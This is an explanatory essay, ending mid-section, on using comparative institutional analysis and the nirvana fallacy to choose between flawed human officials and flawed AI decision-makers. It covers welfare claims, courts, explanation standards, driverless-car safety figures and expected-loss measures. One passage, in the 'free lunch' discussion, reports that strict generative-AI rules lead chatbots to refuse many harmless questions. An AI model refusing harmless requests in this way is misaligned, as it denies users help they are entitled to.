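# Choosing Between Flawed Human and Flawed Machine Decision-Makers by Comparative Institutional Analysis

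## What comparative institutional analysis is

Suppose a welfare agency receives more disability claims than its staff can read carefully. It can leave the claims to rushed officials or pass them to an AI system that works quickly but makes its own mistakes. Either way, some people who qualify will get nothing, and some who don't qualify will get money. Comparative institutional analysis is a method for making such choices. Neil Komesar, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, began developing it in the early 1980s for choosing among markets, courts and legislatures. Its main rule is that a fault in one institution is a reason to move a decision elsewhere only if another available institution would do better. The open question is whether agencies, courts and firms can also use a method built for human institutions to decide when to hand a decision to a machine.

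A *decider* is whatever settles a case or question: a person, a group, an AI system, or an organised process that combines them. An *institution* is a standing process through which many people's actions produce decisions. A market is an institution in this sense, although nobody in it decides the price of bread. The economic historian Douglass North instead used the word for the rules of the game, such as laws and customs. Daniel Cole's *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2013) describes a family of approaches that differ partly because they define "institution" differently. Komesar's approach is the one that compares deciders.

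### Why a goal does not settle who decides

Komesar first tried to explain why judges rule as they do. The leading theory came from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who argued that judge-made law looks as though judges were trying to get resources to the people who value them most. In *In Search of a General Approach to Legal Analysis* (1981), Komesar was willing to accept that goal, but he thought the theory left out that judges must also choose an institution to pursue it, and that choice is among flawed candidates, including the court itself. Komesar's *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994), reviewed by David Luigs in the Michigan Law Review in 1995, extended the claim from explaining law to prescribing it. It argued that most theories of law and policy focus on identifying the right social goal and neglect the choice of who should carry it out.

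The choice of decider matters because a goal is a general statement that someone has to apply to many different facts. Whoever applies it will not know all the facts, and people with an interest in the result will try to influence it. What the public gets therefore depends on how the decider works as well as on its instructions. In Komesar, Poiares Maduro and colleagues' *Understanding Global Governance* (2014), Komesar imagines an oracle that carries out any goal a visitor names. If such an oracle existed, only the goal would be worth arguing about. The official and the AI system could share the goal "pay everyone who qualifies", so that goal gives the agency no reason to prefer either. Komesar also suspected that many disagreements about values are really unspoken judgements about which institutions work.

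Komesar called an institution *inefficient* only if it works less well than another that is actually available. Economists of Posner's school had gathered evidence that legislatures serve special interests, and they concluded that legislation tends to waste resources. Komesar found two claims mixed together in that evidence. The first was that legislators and lobbyists pursue their own advantage. Buyers and sellers do too, and the central idea of market economics is that self-interest can still produce good results overall, so self-interest is no reason to condemn the legislature unless it is also a reason to condemn the market. The second was that organised groups distort what legislatures produce. Komesar accepted this, but held that it shows imperfection, which every human institution shares, rather than inefficiency.

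*Single-institution analysis* is Komesar's name for judging one decider's strengths or flaws without examining the alternatives in the same way. It resembles what the economist Harold Demsetz called the nirvana approach, which means condemning a real arrangement for falling short of an unattainable ideal. Single-institution analysis can lead people to overrate an institution as well as underrate it, and David Skeel describes both errors in the Wisconsin Law Review's 2013 symposium on Komesar's work. Courts may be badly placed to deal with product flaws that do a little harm to many people, but still be better placed than markets or legislatures. Conversely, an issue that suits courts well may suit some other institution even better.

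### Who takes part

Komesar compares institutions by looking at participation, meaning the ways affected people supply information to a decision process, influence it or contest its results. Markets respond to people who buy and sell, legislatures to people who vote, lobby and donate, and courts to people who sue. The interests of people who don't participate mostly go uncounted, so an analyst who wants to predict where an institution will go wrong should find out who won't participate and why.

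Part of the answer comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people in conflict over a resource would trade their way to its most valuable use, no matter who the law first assigned it to. Since bargaining does cost something, some worthwhile trades never happen. Komesar treats these transaction costs as one case of a wider class that includes the costs of voting, lobbying and suing. The largest is usually the cost of information, because a person must learn that a decision affects her, work out where her interest lies and discover how to press it. Organising also has costs, since people with a common interest have to find one another and agree to act. These costs rise with the number of people involved and the complexity of the issue.

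Stakes, meaning what each affected person stands to gain or lose, supply the other part. Here Komesar draws on Mancur Olson, an economist who studied why groups fail to act in their common interest. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who gave it nothing. In a large group where each member has little to gain, each has reason to leave the work to others. A small group with a lot at stake per head finds it much easier to organise. For a single person the two parts combine into a rough condition. She takes part when

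*p* × *s* > *c*

where *s* is her stake, *p* is the chance that her taking part changes the result, and *c* is the cost of information and organisation that falls on her.

The way a loss is spread affects who has reason to act on it. Suppose a firm sells a million people a product with a defect that will injure one buyer in 100,000, and each injury will cost the victim $500,000. Before any accident, each buyer's expected loss is $5, and the expected loss to all buyers together is $5 million. A safer design would cost the firm $2 million, which is $3 million less than the loss it would prevent. But if learning about the defect and pressing for a safety rule would take even $50 worth of a buyer's time, no buyer has a reason to do it, while the firm would gain by spending anything up to $2 million to defeat the rule. The buyers are not foolish to stay out of it. Komesar points out that the same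 person may be well informed and have a lot at stake in one matter, but be an easily misled bystander in the next.

### Legislatures and courts

Komesar calls the political version of the buyers' predicament *minoritarian bias*. A small group with high stakes per head gets its way over a large group whose members each lose too little to notice, even when the large group has more at stake in total. This is the familiar complaint about special interests, and many economic theories of regulation consider only this bias.

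Komesar adds the opposite fault, *majoritarian bias*, in which a large group whose members each gain a little outvotes a small group whose members each lose a lot. This can happen because votes count equally, however strongly each voter feels. The standard example in his work is local zoning. Homeowners can vote for rules that keep new building sparse and expensive, and the costs fall on the owners of undeveloped land and on people who would have liked to move in. Those costs can far exceed anything the homeowners would have been willing to bear themselves. The majority takes notice in this case because a nearby housing development is easy to see and understand. It would probably have overlooked a clause in a tariff schedule. The bias an analyst should expect therefore depends a good deal on information costs, and reducing one bias can worsen the other. A reform that silences organised lobbies,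 for example, also removes one of the few ways an outnumbered group can show how much it stands to lose.

Access to courts is more formal and expensive than access to legislatures. A claimant needs a recognised legal claim, evidence in the required form, and usually a lawyer, which shuts out nearly everyone with a small stake. But a single person with a large stake can start the process without persuading a majority.

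Judges also depend less than legislators on voters and donors, which protects them from both political biases. But Komesar argued in 1981 that courts, without money or votes to go by, are bad at judging how much people want things. Judges' independence can also change. By Komesar's account in 2014, elections for American state appellate judges had long been quiet and largely non-partisan. Then the stakes rose, probably because of fights over accident law, and interested parties began to put serious money into the elections.

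The third feature is limited reach. Courts are small and take disputes one at a time. A legislature can regulate a whole industry with one statute, but a court that second-guessed every such statute would soon do little else. Komesar used this to explain a retreat by the Supreme Court. In the early twentieth century the Court struck down many economic regulations, using increasingly elaborate categories to separate permitted laws from forbidden ones. By the end of the 1930s it had largely stopped. Komesar thought it more plausible that the justices had lost confidence in their own ability to sort the laws than that they had come to trust markets less or legislatures more, which is the usual explanation. His reading illustrates that whoever chooses among imperfect decision-makers is also imperfect, though he conceded that political threats to the Court's structure may also explain the retreat.

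### Two examples: pollution and product injuries

The pollution case shows what we miss when we vary only one institution in an analysis. Posner starts from a man who uses his neighbour's garage without permission. A court will order him out even if he argues that his use of it is more valuable. Posner says this makes economic sense because two neighbours can bargain easily, so the man can rent the garage if he values it more. But a factory whose smoke drifts over a whole district cannot bargain with everyone, so the court should award damages for the harm and let the factory decide whether to pay or to clean up. Posner's general rule is that courts should order the conduct to stop when transaction costs are low and award damages when they are high.

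Komesar objected that only the market varies in quality under this rule, while the court is equally good in every case. Nearly everything that makes the smoke case hard for a market also makes it hard for a court. There are more victims, so a court has more lawsuits to process. The damage is harder to prove and to value than in a simple trespass. Because the damage is hard to value, the two sides are more likely to disagree about what a court would award, and so less likely to settle. Worst of all, many victims lose too little to make suing worthwhile, so the damages a court awards will fall short of the harm, and a factory that pays them in full will still pollute too much.

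The outcome of *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970) depended on this. Landowners near a cement plant in New York's Hudson Valley proved that its dust was harming them. A majority of the state's highest court awarded them permanent damages but refused to order the plant to stop, because closing it would have cost far more than the plaintiffs were losing. Posner's rule gives the same answer. The dissenting judge would have issued the order, out of concern for the many other people in the valley who were breathing dust from such plants and were unlikely ever to sue. Komesar thought a judge who cared only about efficiency could have joined either side. If the absent victims' losses were large enough, damages paid only to the few who sued would give polluters the wrong incentive. The majority replied that a legislature is the proper place to weigh such things. But a legislature is a third imperfect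 institution, and minoritarian bias tends to leave out thinly spread victims there as well. Komesar did not say who was right, but he said the answer depends on how much of the harm fell on people who would never appear in court.

Product injuries show that one person's stakes can change over time, which the pollution case does not show. Before an accident, the buyers in the invented example each had $5 at risk and ignored it. Afterwards, ten of them have lost $500,000 apiece. If a lawsuit costs $100,000, each of the ten has reason to sue if the chance of winning is better than one in five. A firm that foresees $5 million in damages will spend the $2 million on a safer design, so ten lawsuits, or just the prospect of them, protect a million people who ignored the defect. A legislature deals mostly with people before the accident, when only the manufacturer is paying attention, while a court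 hears from them afterwards. This is the main reason to think that courts, though slow and expensive, may handle such injuries better than legislatures do.

The advantage depends on how the harm is spread among buyers. If the defect instead costs every buyer $5, the total is still $5 million, but nobody sues.

Komesar's *Injuries and Institutions* (1990) considers proposals to reform accident law in this light. He agreed with the reformers that the American system of injury lawsuits was very expensive and could badly distort behaviour, but he thought these faults gave little guidance on which reforms to adopt. One proposal was that juries should follow a fixed schedule of damages instead of setting the amounts themselves. Somebody must write the schedule, so the proposal moves a decision from juries and judges to legislatures and agencies, where manufacturers have the most influence over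 rules on defective products. He complained that reformers described the faults of the existing system at length and then offered "black box" substitutes, whose workings nobody had examined. He also observed that calls for reform are often loudest where the existing system does most good. The theory helps explain this, since the firms that lawsuits restrain most have the most to gain from lobbying against them.

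### Why institutions get worse together

In the smoke case the market and the court failed for overlapping reasons, and Komesar came to regard this as normal. As more people are involved and issues grow more complex, information becomes harder to get for everyone who might take part in any institution. He writes in the 2014 book that "institutions tend to move together." Thinly spread losses, for example, go unrepresented in lobbying, litigation and buying decisions. According to the publisher's summary of *Law's Limits*, Komesar's study of American property rights, growing numbers and complexity also strain courts and rights and produce hard choices among institutions.

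Komesar concludes that property owners most need protection from government in the same conditions that make it hardest for courts to provide it. Landowners may, for example, turn to the courts when local majorities abuse their power over zoning. In 1986 David Lucas bought two seaside lots in South Carolina. Two years later the state, worried about beach erosion, passed a law that barred him from building on them. The US Supreme Court decided in 1992 that a regulation that destroys all the commercial value of land requires compensation. Applied broadly, the ruling could have restrained zoning boards across the country. But the Court had to make an exception for uses that would count as a nuisance to others, so courts must decide case by case what a nuisance is.

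Institutions that get worse together can do so at different rates, and the comparison depends on that difference. Komesar's best example comes from negligence law. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a famous 1932 decision about barges lost in a storm, a court held a tug owner liable for not carrying a radio that would have picked up the weather report. Few tugs carried one, but the custom of the trade was no defence. In medical malpractice, by contrast, a doctor who followed the custom of the profession usually wins. If courts looked only at markets, they would do the reverse, because barge owners are sophisticated customers who can demand radios from tug operators, whereas patients can hardly judge what they are buying. The rulings make sense once juries are considered, since anyone can judge whether a tug ought to carry a radio, but few jurors can judge a surgical technique. The market works less well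 in medicine than in towing, but the jury's ability to judge declines even more, so custom is the better guide in malpractice cases despite the market's defects.

A decider may therefore be performing badly, and getting worse, and still be the right one to keep. Choosing a goal also doesn't settle which institution should pursue it. Komesar regards it as an open question, in most of the settings where it matters, whether markets serve efficiency, politics serves fair distribution and courts serve liberty, as people commonly assume. Many comparisons will be close and will depend on facts that a framework cannot supply, which helps to explain the complaint that he reaches few verdicts. In *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism* (2013), Gregory Shaffer, a sympathetic critic, calls the method "empty" unless someone studies how real institutions operate in particular settings.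 Komesar had already admitted in his 1981 article that the approach had been tested only against his own experience and intuition.

### Extending the theory to AI

Komesar developed the theory for human institutions, so applying it to AI is an extension. Other scholars had already applied it to new subjects. In the Wisconsin Law Review symposium, Wendy Wagner uses it to ask why procedures meant to open government agencies to the public can discourage people from taking part, and Peter Swire applies it to medical privacy and cybersecurity. Both studies still compare human institutions.

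Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai compare human decision-makers with machines directly. Their *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, published in The Regulatory Review in 2022, treats an algorithm as any series of steps that leads to a result, which includes recipes as well as computer programs. It argues that the key question for officials considering AI is how it compares with human decision-making. Their *Assessing Automated Administration* starts with the well-documented errors and biases of individual judgement and group decisions. This comparison applies Komesar's first lesson to people and machines, and the lesson seems to transfer easily. An AI system that wrongly refuses one claim in twenty is imperfect, but whether it is inefficient depends on how well an official would decide the same claims.

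The participation theory transfers less neatly to AI systems. In Komesar's account, courts and legislatures usually go wrong because someone did not participate. An AI system may refuse a valid claim because of a gap in its training data, which no pattern of voting or suing explains. But people choose the system, decide which errors it should avoid most, and fix or fail to fix its mistakes, and they respond to pressure much as legislators do. The system is therefore not an oracle that will simply pursue whatever goal it is given. A company trying to win a contract has a lot at stake in these choices, while a claimant who may never learn that a machine read her form has little chance to influence them.

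*Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (2024) uses principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party gives a task to another whose interests or information may differ, to reach a similar position. It finds that research on human agents helps with algorithmic ones, although the two cases are not identical, and that problems with algorithmic agents are best handled through the institutions that produce and spread useful information and judgements about the algorithms. For the agency with too many claims, the comparison between the official and the AI system then also includes the supervisors and appeal tribunals that catch some of the official's mistakes, and the people who buy the system, set its thresholds and hear complaints about it.

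## The error of judging one decision-maker alone

It is a mistake to list the faults of either the official or the AI system and conclude, without comparing them, that the other should decide. Harold Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, described this mistake during a dispute about who should pay for research. Kenneth Arrow had argued in 1962 that private firms invest too little in invention because it is risky, and concluded that the government, or some other body that doesn't seek profit, would have to finance it. Demsetz objected that Arrow had reached this conclusion by examining only the firms. Arrow mentioned some problems with government funding near the end of his paper, but they did not change his verdict on the market. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), which is sympathetic to Demsetz, compares the mistake to that of a skating judge who watches one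 skater and gives the prize to the other.

In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), Demsetz allows analysts to use an ideal as a standard, as long as they compare every practical alternative with it and choose the one likely to come closest. Analysts who take the nirvana approach compare only the existing arrangement with the ideal, and call that arrangement inefficient when they find a gap.

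### The argument step by step

Applied to deciders, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The present decider makes mistakes.
2. Every decider that could replace it also makes mistakes.
3. One of them will decide, because refusing to choose leaves the present decider in place.

If *D* stands for how far a decider's results fall short of the goal, and *K* for the cost of bringing in a replacement, the nirvana approach recommends replacement whenever *D*(present) > 0. The comparative approach recommends it only when

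*D*(present) > *D*(alternative) + *K*

for at least one available alternative. Suppose that officials' mistakes cost claimants and taxpayers $12 million a year, that an AI system's mistakes would cost $9 million, and that running and supervising the system would cost $2 million more than the agency spends now. The agency should switch, for a gain of $1 million. If the extra cost were $4 million, it should keep the officials, even though they do more damage.

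The second premise is easy to accept, but it does not imply that all deciders are equally bad, so it is no reason to dismiss a particular fault. The third premise is more open to dispute, because some decisions need not be made. If neither detectives nor software can tell which teenagers will commit crimes, a police force can stop drawing up lists of likely offenders. Stopping is then one of the alternatives, with its own benefits and drawbacks.

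### Three fallacies

Demsetz thought the nirvana approach makes people prone to three fallacies. In *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025), the legal scholar Jiawei Zhang finds all three in proposals for regulating AI.

Arrow commits the "grass is always greener" fallacy when he infers the merits of government from the faults of firms. Zhang sees the same mistake when people demand human oversight of an AI system because the system is unreliable. Its unreliability doesn't show that a person would catch its mistakes or make fewer. Supporters of government licensing for AI models reason similarly if they point to the companies' profit motive without asking whether officials have the knowledge and speed to do better. But Zhang also suggests that market pressure will lead AI companies to reduce risks voluntarily, and that claim needs the same scrutiny. Users may notice when a chatbot gives them bad answers,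 but they have much less reason to notice a risk that falls on someone else.

The "free lunch" fallacy is the mistake of treating a remedy as if it had no drawbacks. Arrow observed that inventors could not fully shift the risk of failure to others, because the economy lacked markets for the necessary contracts. Demsetz replied that such markets are expensive to run, and that their absence is not a waste if they would cost more than they are worth. Zhang gives the example of China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI. One article bans so many kinds of output that Zhang reads it as a demand for zero risk. A company's safest response is to make its chatbot refuse many questions, so users lose harmless answers along with harmful ones. Zhang doesn't measure this loss, so the example shows a drawback of the rule but doesn't prove that the rule does more harm than good.

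Someone commits the "people could be different" fallacy by condemning an arrangement because it would work better if people behaved better. Insured people tend to take less care, which economists call moral hazard, so insurers leave some risks uncovered. Demsetz compared those risks to iron ore that miners leave in the ground because it costs too much to dig up, which nobody takes as evidence that mining is inefficient. Zhang applies the idea to a proposed legal duty on language models to tell the truth, which Zhang thinks assumes a world where people never speak carelessly. The idea fits this case only loosely, because people's carelessness is hard to change, whereas developers can retrain a model and may well be able to make it more truthful than the average speaker. A rule that an official must carefully check 300 machine decisions a day is closer to what Demsetz had in mind, because it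 would work only if officials never got tired or bored.

### Idealised officials and idealised machines

An analyst can also err by comparing one decision-maker as it is with the other as it ought to be. In *Interpretation and Institutions*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2002) criticised legal theorists from Jeremy Bentham to Ronald Dworkin for neglecting how institutions really work. They argued that anyone judging a theory of how to read statutes and constitutions must ask how actual judges would use it and how it would affect other institutions. Suppose a scholar wants judges to repair badly drafted statutes by following their purpose instead of their wording. This proposal assumes a realistic legislature that drafts carelessly and an ideal judge who reliably works out what the legislature wanted. Real judges might guess wrong so often that the careless wording would be a better guide to what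 the legislature wanted.

In a published *Reply*, Richard Posner called the advice to consider institutions "correct but obvious". He denied that earlier scholars had neglected it and complained that Sunstein and Vermeule offered no feasible way to study institutions better. The principle may well be obvious, but people who accept it don't always follow it, as the debate about AI shows.

Some people compare a real AI system with an ideal official. Psychologists call the tendency to prefer a worse human decision to a better algorithmic one *algorithm aversion*. Zhang lists five causes identified by Cass Sunstein and Jared Gaffe. People want to keep control, and they feel moral or emotional distaste for judgement by an algorithm. They also believe that some experts know things no algorithm could use, don't know why algorithms perform well, and forgive a person's mistake more readily than a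 machine's. Not all of these are errors. Unequal forgiveness distorts a comparison of accuracy, but a wish for control is a preference that a comparison can take into account. Whether an expert has special knowledge is a factual question whose answer varies from job to job.

In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue against comparing government algorithms with an ideal official. Critics call these algorithms complex, inscrutable and prone to bias, but Coglianese and Lai reply that the officials and committees who decide now have the same faults. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, they support this with evidence that American officials who handle disability claims reach markedly different results from one another, and that judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race. Committees may not help, since groups tend to exaggerate a bias that their members share. They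 also cite projections that an algorithm for bail decisions could cut jailing by up to 42 per cent with no rise in crime, and that an algorithm for choosing which factories to inspect could increase the number of water polluters caught by as much as 600 per cent. They add that an agency may find it easier to correct a bias in one shared algorithm than to retrain a large staff.

Coglianese and Lai want officials to decide case by case whether to use AI. In their essay for The Regulatory Review, they say an agency should first check that it can state its goal precisely and has relevant, up-to-date data, and then test whether the system improves on present practice. But they depart from this rule when they write that human limitations "almost singlehandedly make the case" for using AI in government. A list of human failings can't make that case. Two of their examples, the Bay of Pigs invasion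 and the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, show that groups of officials can decide terribly, but as they concede, this doesn't mean that AI would have prevented either disaster.

Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), call this kind of inference the "Awful Human Argument": people decide badly, so machines would decide better. They object that the conclusion doesn't follow and, more deeply, that a machine changes what the official's job is rather than simply doing it better or worse. They describe the comparison as "apples and oranges, not rotten apples to fresh ones".

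Solove and Matsumi's best example is criminal sentencing. A court can use software to predict whether a defendant will offend again, but the prediction doesn't determine how much that risk should matter beside fairness to the defendant and the other purposes of punishment. Once the judge has a score, she may give the risk more weight than before, because the number looks objective and she would have to justify departing from it. The prediction is also hard to check, since the sentence affects whether the person reoffends. Software could therefore predict better than judges do and still make sentences worse. Solove and Matsumi also see some value in human inconsistency. Where a society is divided about what is fair, differences between officials may reflect that division, whereas a single algorithm would apply one view of fairness to everyone.

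Solove and Matsumi, writing for a symposium held in November 2023, worried that machines push decisions towards facts that come as numbers. That part of their case has aged, because language models can now read a claimant's letter or a doctor's notes. Their point about changing the job still holds. People can still choose sensibly between human and machine decision-makers once they know what they want the decisions to achieve, but an agency should not pick a goal because a machine can measure it. If the agency wants to find out who is too ill to work, testing its AI system only on how well it reproduces officials' past decisions tests it on a different job.

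Solove and Matsumi face a similar challenge from the other side. They value human decisions for the role of emotion and moral judgement in them, but an official with five minutes for each claim may have little chance to use either.

### Whether machines should explain more than people do

In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords recommended that nobody use an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it could fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks, whose workings are very hard to interpret. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) objected in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that human decision-makers don't meet this standard either.

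A loan officer can give reasons for refusing a loan, but those reasons may not be what caused the refusal. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks that much depends on the first few seconds and on how much the officer likes the applicant. People are often wrong about their own motives and supply a respectable reason afterwards. We accept such reasons anyway, because an explanation in terms of beliefs and aims is usually all we need. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, we don't ask what her neurons were doing. Zerilli and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished such explanations from those based on physics or design. They would ask both machines and people for the main reasons for this result instead of another. A stricter rule for machines could lead us to reject a more accurate system in favour of an official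 whose mind nobody can inspect.

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends a higher standard for machines. Its main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, in which 189 people died. The plane had software that adjusted its angle and relied heavily on one sensor. When the sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. We could explain this at Dennett's level of beliefs and aims by saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and corrected it, but this explanation leaves out the fault. Engineers had to look at the design to find the fault and know what to change.

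Günther and Kasirzadeh argue more broadly that we should require more transparency from algorithms than from people. Everyone in the dispute agrees that consequential decisions should be as transparent as we can reasonably make them, and we can usually find out more about how an algorithm works than about how a brain does. We can also redesign an algorithm much more easily than a person, which makes us more responsible for what it does.

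Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, gives a different reason for asking more of machines. Human brains evolved slowly and work in much the same way, so even people who can't explain their decisions tend to go wrong in familiar ways. AI systems differ in their data, design and instructions, and they change quickly, so they may discriminate in ways that no person would and that nobody thinks to look for. Hill overstates how uniform people are, given how much disability officials disagree. But if machine errors are less familiar, a machine's good record on past cases is weaker evidence of how it will handle unusual new ones.

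Much of the disagreement goes away if we ask who needs the explanation. A claimant needs reasons she can check and dispute, whether a person or a machine decided. A contributor to Verfassungsblog argues for keeping the ordinary human standard for this purpose, because it makes the agency answer for its decision in plain language, however the decision was reached. An engineer looking for a fault that could affect thousands of claims needs to see the design. It makes sense to require that access for software but not for brains, because with software it is often possible. Setting different requirements for people and software need not be a double standard if the benefit of each requirement justifies the burden it imposes.

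Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that their higher standard is only a default, which the benefits of a powerful but opaque system could override, but someone would have to demonstrate those benefits. The British Psychological Society made this point about a group of psychologists who opposed stricter transparency rules for "inscrutable yet more accurate" algorithms. The psychologists' argument depends on the algorithms being more accurate, which needs clear evidence in hiring, healthcare and punishment.

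### The cost of waiting for better driverless cars

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves built to estimate how many lives would be lost by keeping driverless cars off the road until they were nearly perfect. They ran it for 500 possible futures, varying how fast the cars improved, how fast people bought them, and how safe ordinary cars became.

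In one of Kalra and Groves's scenarios, Americans can buy driverless cars from 2020, when the cars are 10 per cent safer than the average driver. The cars become about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another scenario, regulators wait until 2040, when the cars are almost perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives over the long term in all their scenarios. Over the short term, it saved more lives in "nearly all conditions", according to the passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

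RAND stresses that cars learn faster when more of them are on the road. But in the first future the cars become nearly perfect only about five years sooner than in the second, so faster learning can explain only part of the gap. Much of the rest must come from people starting to replace their old cars 20 years earlier. The result therefore depends heavily on the public continuing to accept the cars after they have killed people. Kalra warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the cars should probably be released when they were between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles, and said this had not influenced the work.

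Neither future came about. Companies began by running driverless taxi fleets in a few cities, rather than selling slightly safer driverless cars to the public in 2020. Waymo, which operates one of these services, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

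| Type of crash | Waymo cars, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Fewer crashes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |

These figures come from Waymo's own analysis, but it uses crash reports that the federal regulator requires, and outsiders can download the data. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered the first 56.7 million miles. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo says that no perfect comparison exists. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers never report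 to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. The comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

The choice of human benchmark matters too. Waymo compares its cars with the average of all drivers in the area, including drunk and distracted ones. This is sensible for measuring the cars' effect on current road safety. But a passenger who would otherwise have taken an ordinary taxi wants to know how Waymo compares with taxi drivers, and Waymo says that no public data allows that comparison. Its cars would presumably have a smaller advantage over a sober and attentive driver.

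For serious injuries, Waymo's cars have already passed the 90 per cent improvement that RAND called nearly perfect. Waymo did this without selling millions of barely better cars, so we can't use its record to judge whether an early mass release would have been wise. But the record does show that further waiting would lead to more injuries, since average human drivers would have had about 841 more crashes with injuries over the same miles. A city with similar streets that wants to keep such cars out now needs a reason other than their average safety, such as the risk that one fault could affect a whole fleet.

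### Whether comparison excuses bad systems

A critic may worry that comparison excuses bad systems. If officials wrongly refuse one valid claim in eight, a company can sell the agency a system that wrongly refuses one in ten and present it as an improvement. Some of Demsetz's admirers give grounds for this worry. Demsetz only supposed, for the sake of argument, that markets for inventors' risks would cost more than they were worth. The Fraser Institute account treats the absence of such markets as a market success, which assumes what a comparison is meant to find out. It also treats rice subsidies as evidence that government is inefficient, without comparing other ways of making farm policy.

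An improved human process is also an alternative, so the method doesn't favour whatever exists or whatever is slightly better. In early 2022 the US tax authority estimated its backlog at as many as 35 million returns, and it planned to hire up to 10,000 people to work through them. In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese and Lai use the backlog to illustrate what algorithms could do for government. The hiring plan was a rival solution and should have been tested alongside the algorithms. The welfare agency could similarly hire more staff, shorten its claim form or have a second official read every refusal. If officials with a shorter form would do better than the AI system, the agency should shorten the form, even if the system does better than the officials do now.

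Reforms must pass the same test as machines. A plan to train officials out of their biases has little value if such training rarely works, however good the officials would be if it did. If hiring and training will take three years, the agency must choose between its present officials and the AI system for that period. It might use the system on a short contract until the new staff arrive. The risk is that the agency then loses interest in hiring and its experienced officials leave. Adopting the system would then have removed an alternative to it, and the agency should count that loss as a disadvantage of adoption.

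## What it means for one decision-maker to decide better

The welfare agency needs a measure of how well each candidate decides, including its present officials, the same officials with a shorter claim form, and the AI system. The share of claims that each gets wrong is an inadequate measure because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. Someone too ill to work may lose her home if an official refuses her valid claim, whereas the public loses some money if the official grants an invalid one.

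A more useful definition is that one decision-maker is better than another if its decisions have a lower *expected loss* for a stated goal. To calculate expected loss, the agency lists the kinds of mistake a decision-maker can make, scores each by how much it harms the goal, multiplies each score by how often the mistake is likely to happen, and adds up the results.

### Why the error rate can mislead

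Suppose the agency thinks a wrong denial does five times as much harm as a wrong grant, and it tests both decision-makers on the same 10,000 claims.

| Decider | Wrong denials (cost 5 each) | Wrong grants (cost 1 each) | All mistakes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 2,800 |
| AI system | 600 | 200 | 800 | 3,200 |

The AI system has a lower error rate than the officials, 8 per cent against 12 per cent, but does more harm because more of its mistakes are of the more harmful kind. An agency that compared only the error rates would choose the wrong decision-maker.

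The costs of 5 and 1 express a judgement about what the agency is for, so no test of accuracy can supply them. They needn't be exact, though. If a wrong denial costs *r* times as much as a wrong grant, the two deciders do equal harm when

400*r* + 800 = 600*r* + 200

which gives *r* = 3. Anyone who thinks a wrong denial is more than three times as bad should prefer the officials. People who disagree about whether the right number is 5 or 20 can still agree on that.

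The agency may also be able to reduce the system's loss without improving its predictions. Suppose the system estimates the probability *q* that a claim is valid. The expected loss is 5*q* from refusing the claim and 1 − *q* from granting it, so granting does less harm on average whenever *q* is above one in six. A developer who only wants to minimise mistakes will set the cut-off at one in two. The system will then refuse a claim with a 30 per cent chance of being valid, even though the agency would rather grant it. If a lower cut-off led to 300 wrong denials and 1,000 wrong grants, the system's loss would fall to 2,500. It would then make more mistakes than the officials but do less harm. The agency could also tell its officials to give claimants the benefit of the doubt, which might reduce their loss too.

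Published comparisons often report accuracy alone. Cass Sunstein, quoted by Conversable Economist, notes that in the median study comparing formulas with clinicians, the formulas were right 73 per cent of the time and the clinicians 68 per cent. Sunstein calls such gains modest, though they add up when a hospital system applies them to very many patients. But a hospital would still need to know whether the formula misses more of the dangerous illnesses than clinicians do.

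### Outcomes that nobody sees

The table assumes that the agency knows which decisions were wrong, but often it can't know. It may later discover that a claimant it paid was fit to work all along, whereas a claimant it refused may disappear from its records.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in bail decisions. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The judge wants to know whether the defendant would miss a court date or commit a crime if released, but nobody learns this about a defendant who stays in jail. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because past decisions select which cases have a known outcome (the "label"). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that it arises wherever someone screens people, as lenders and employers do.

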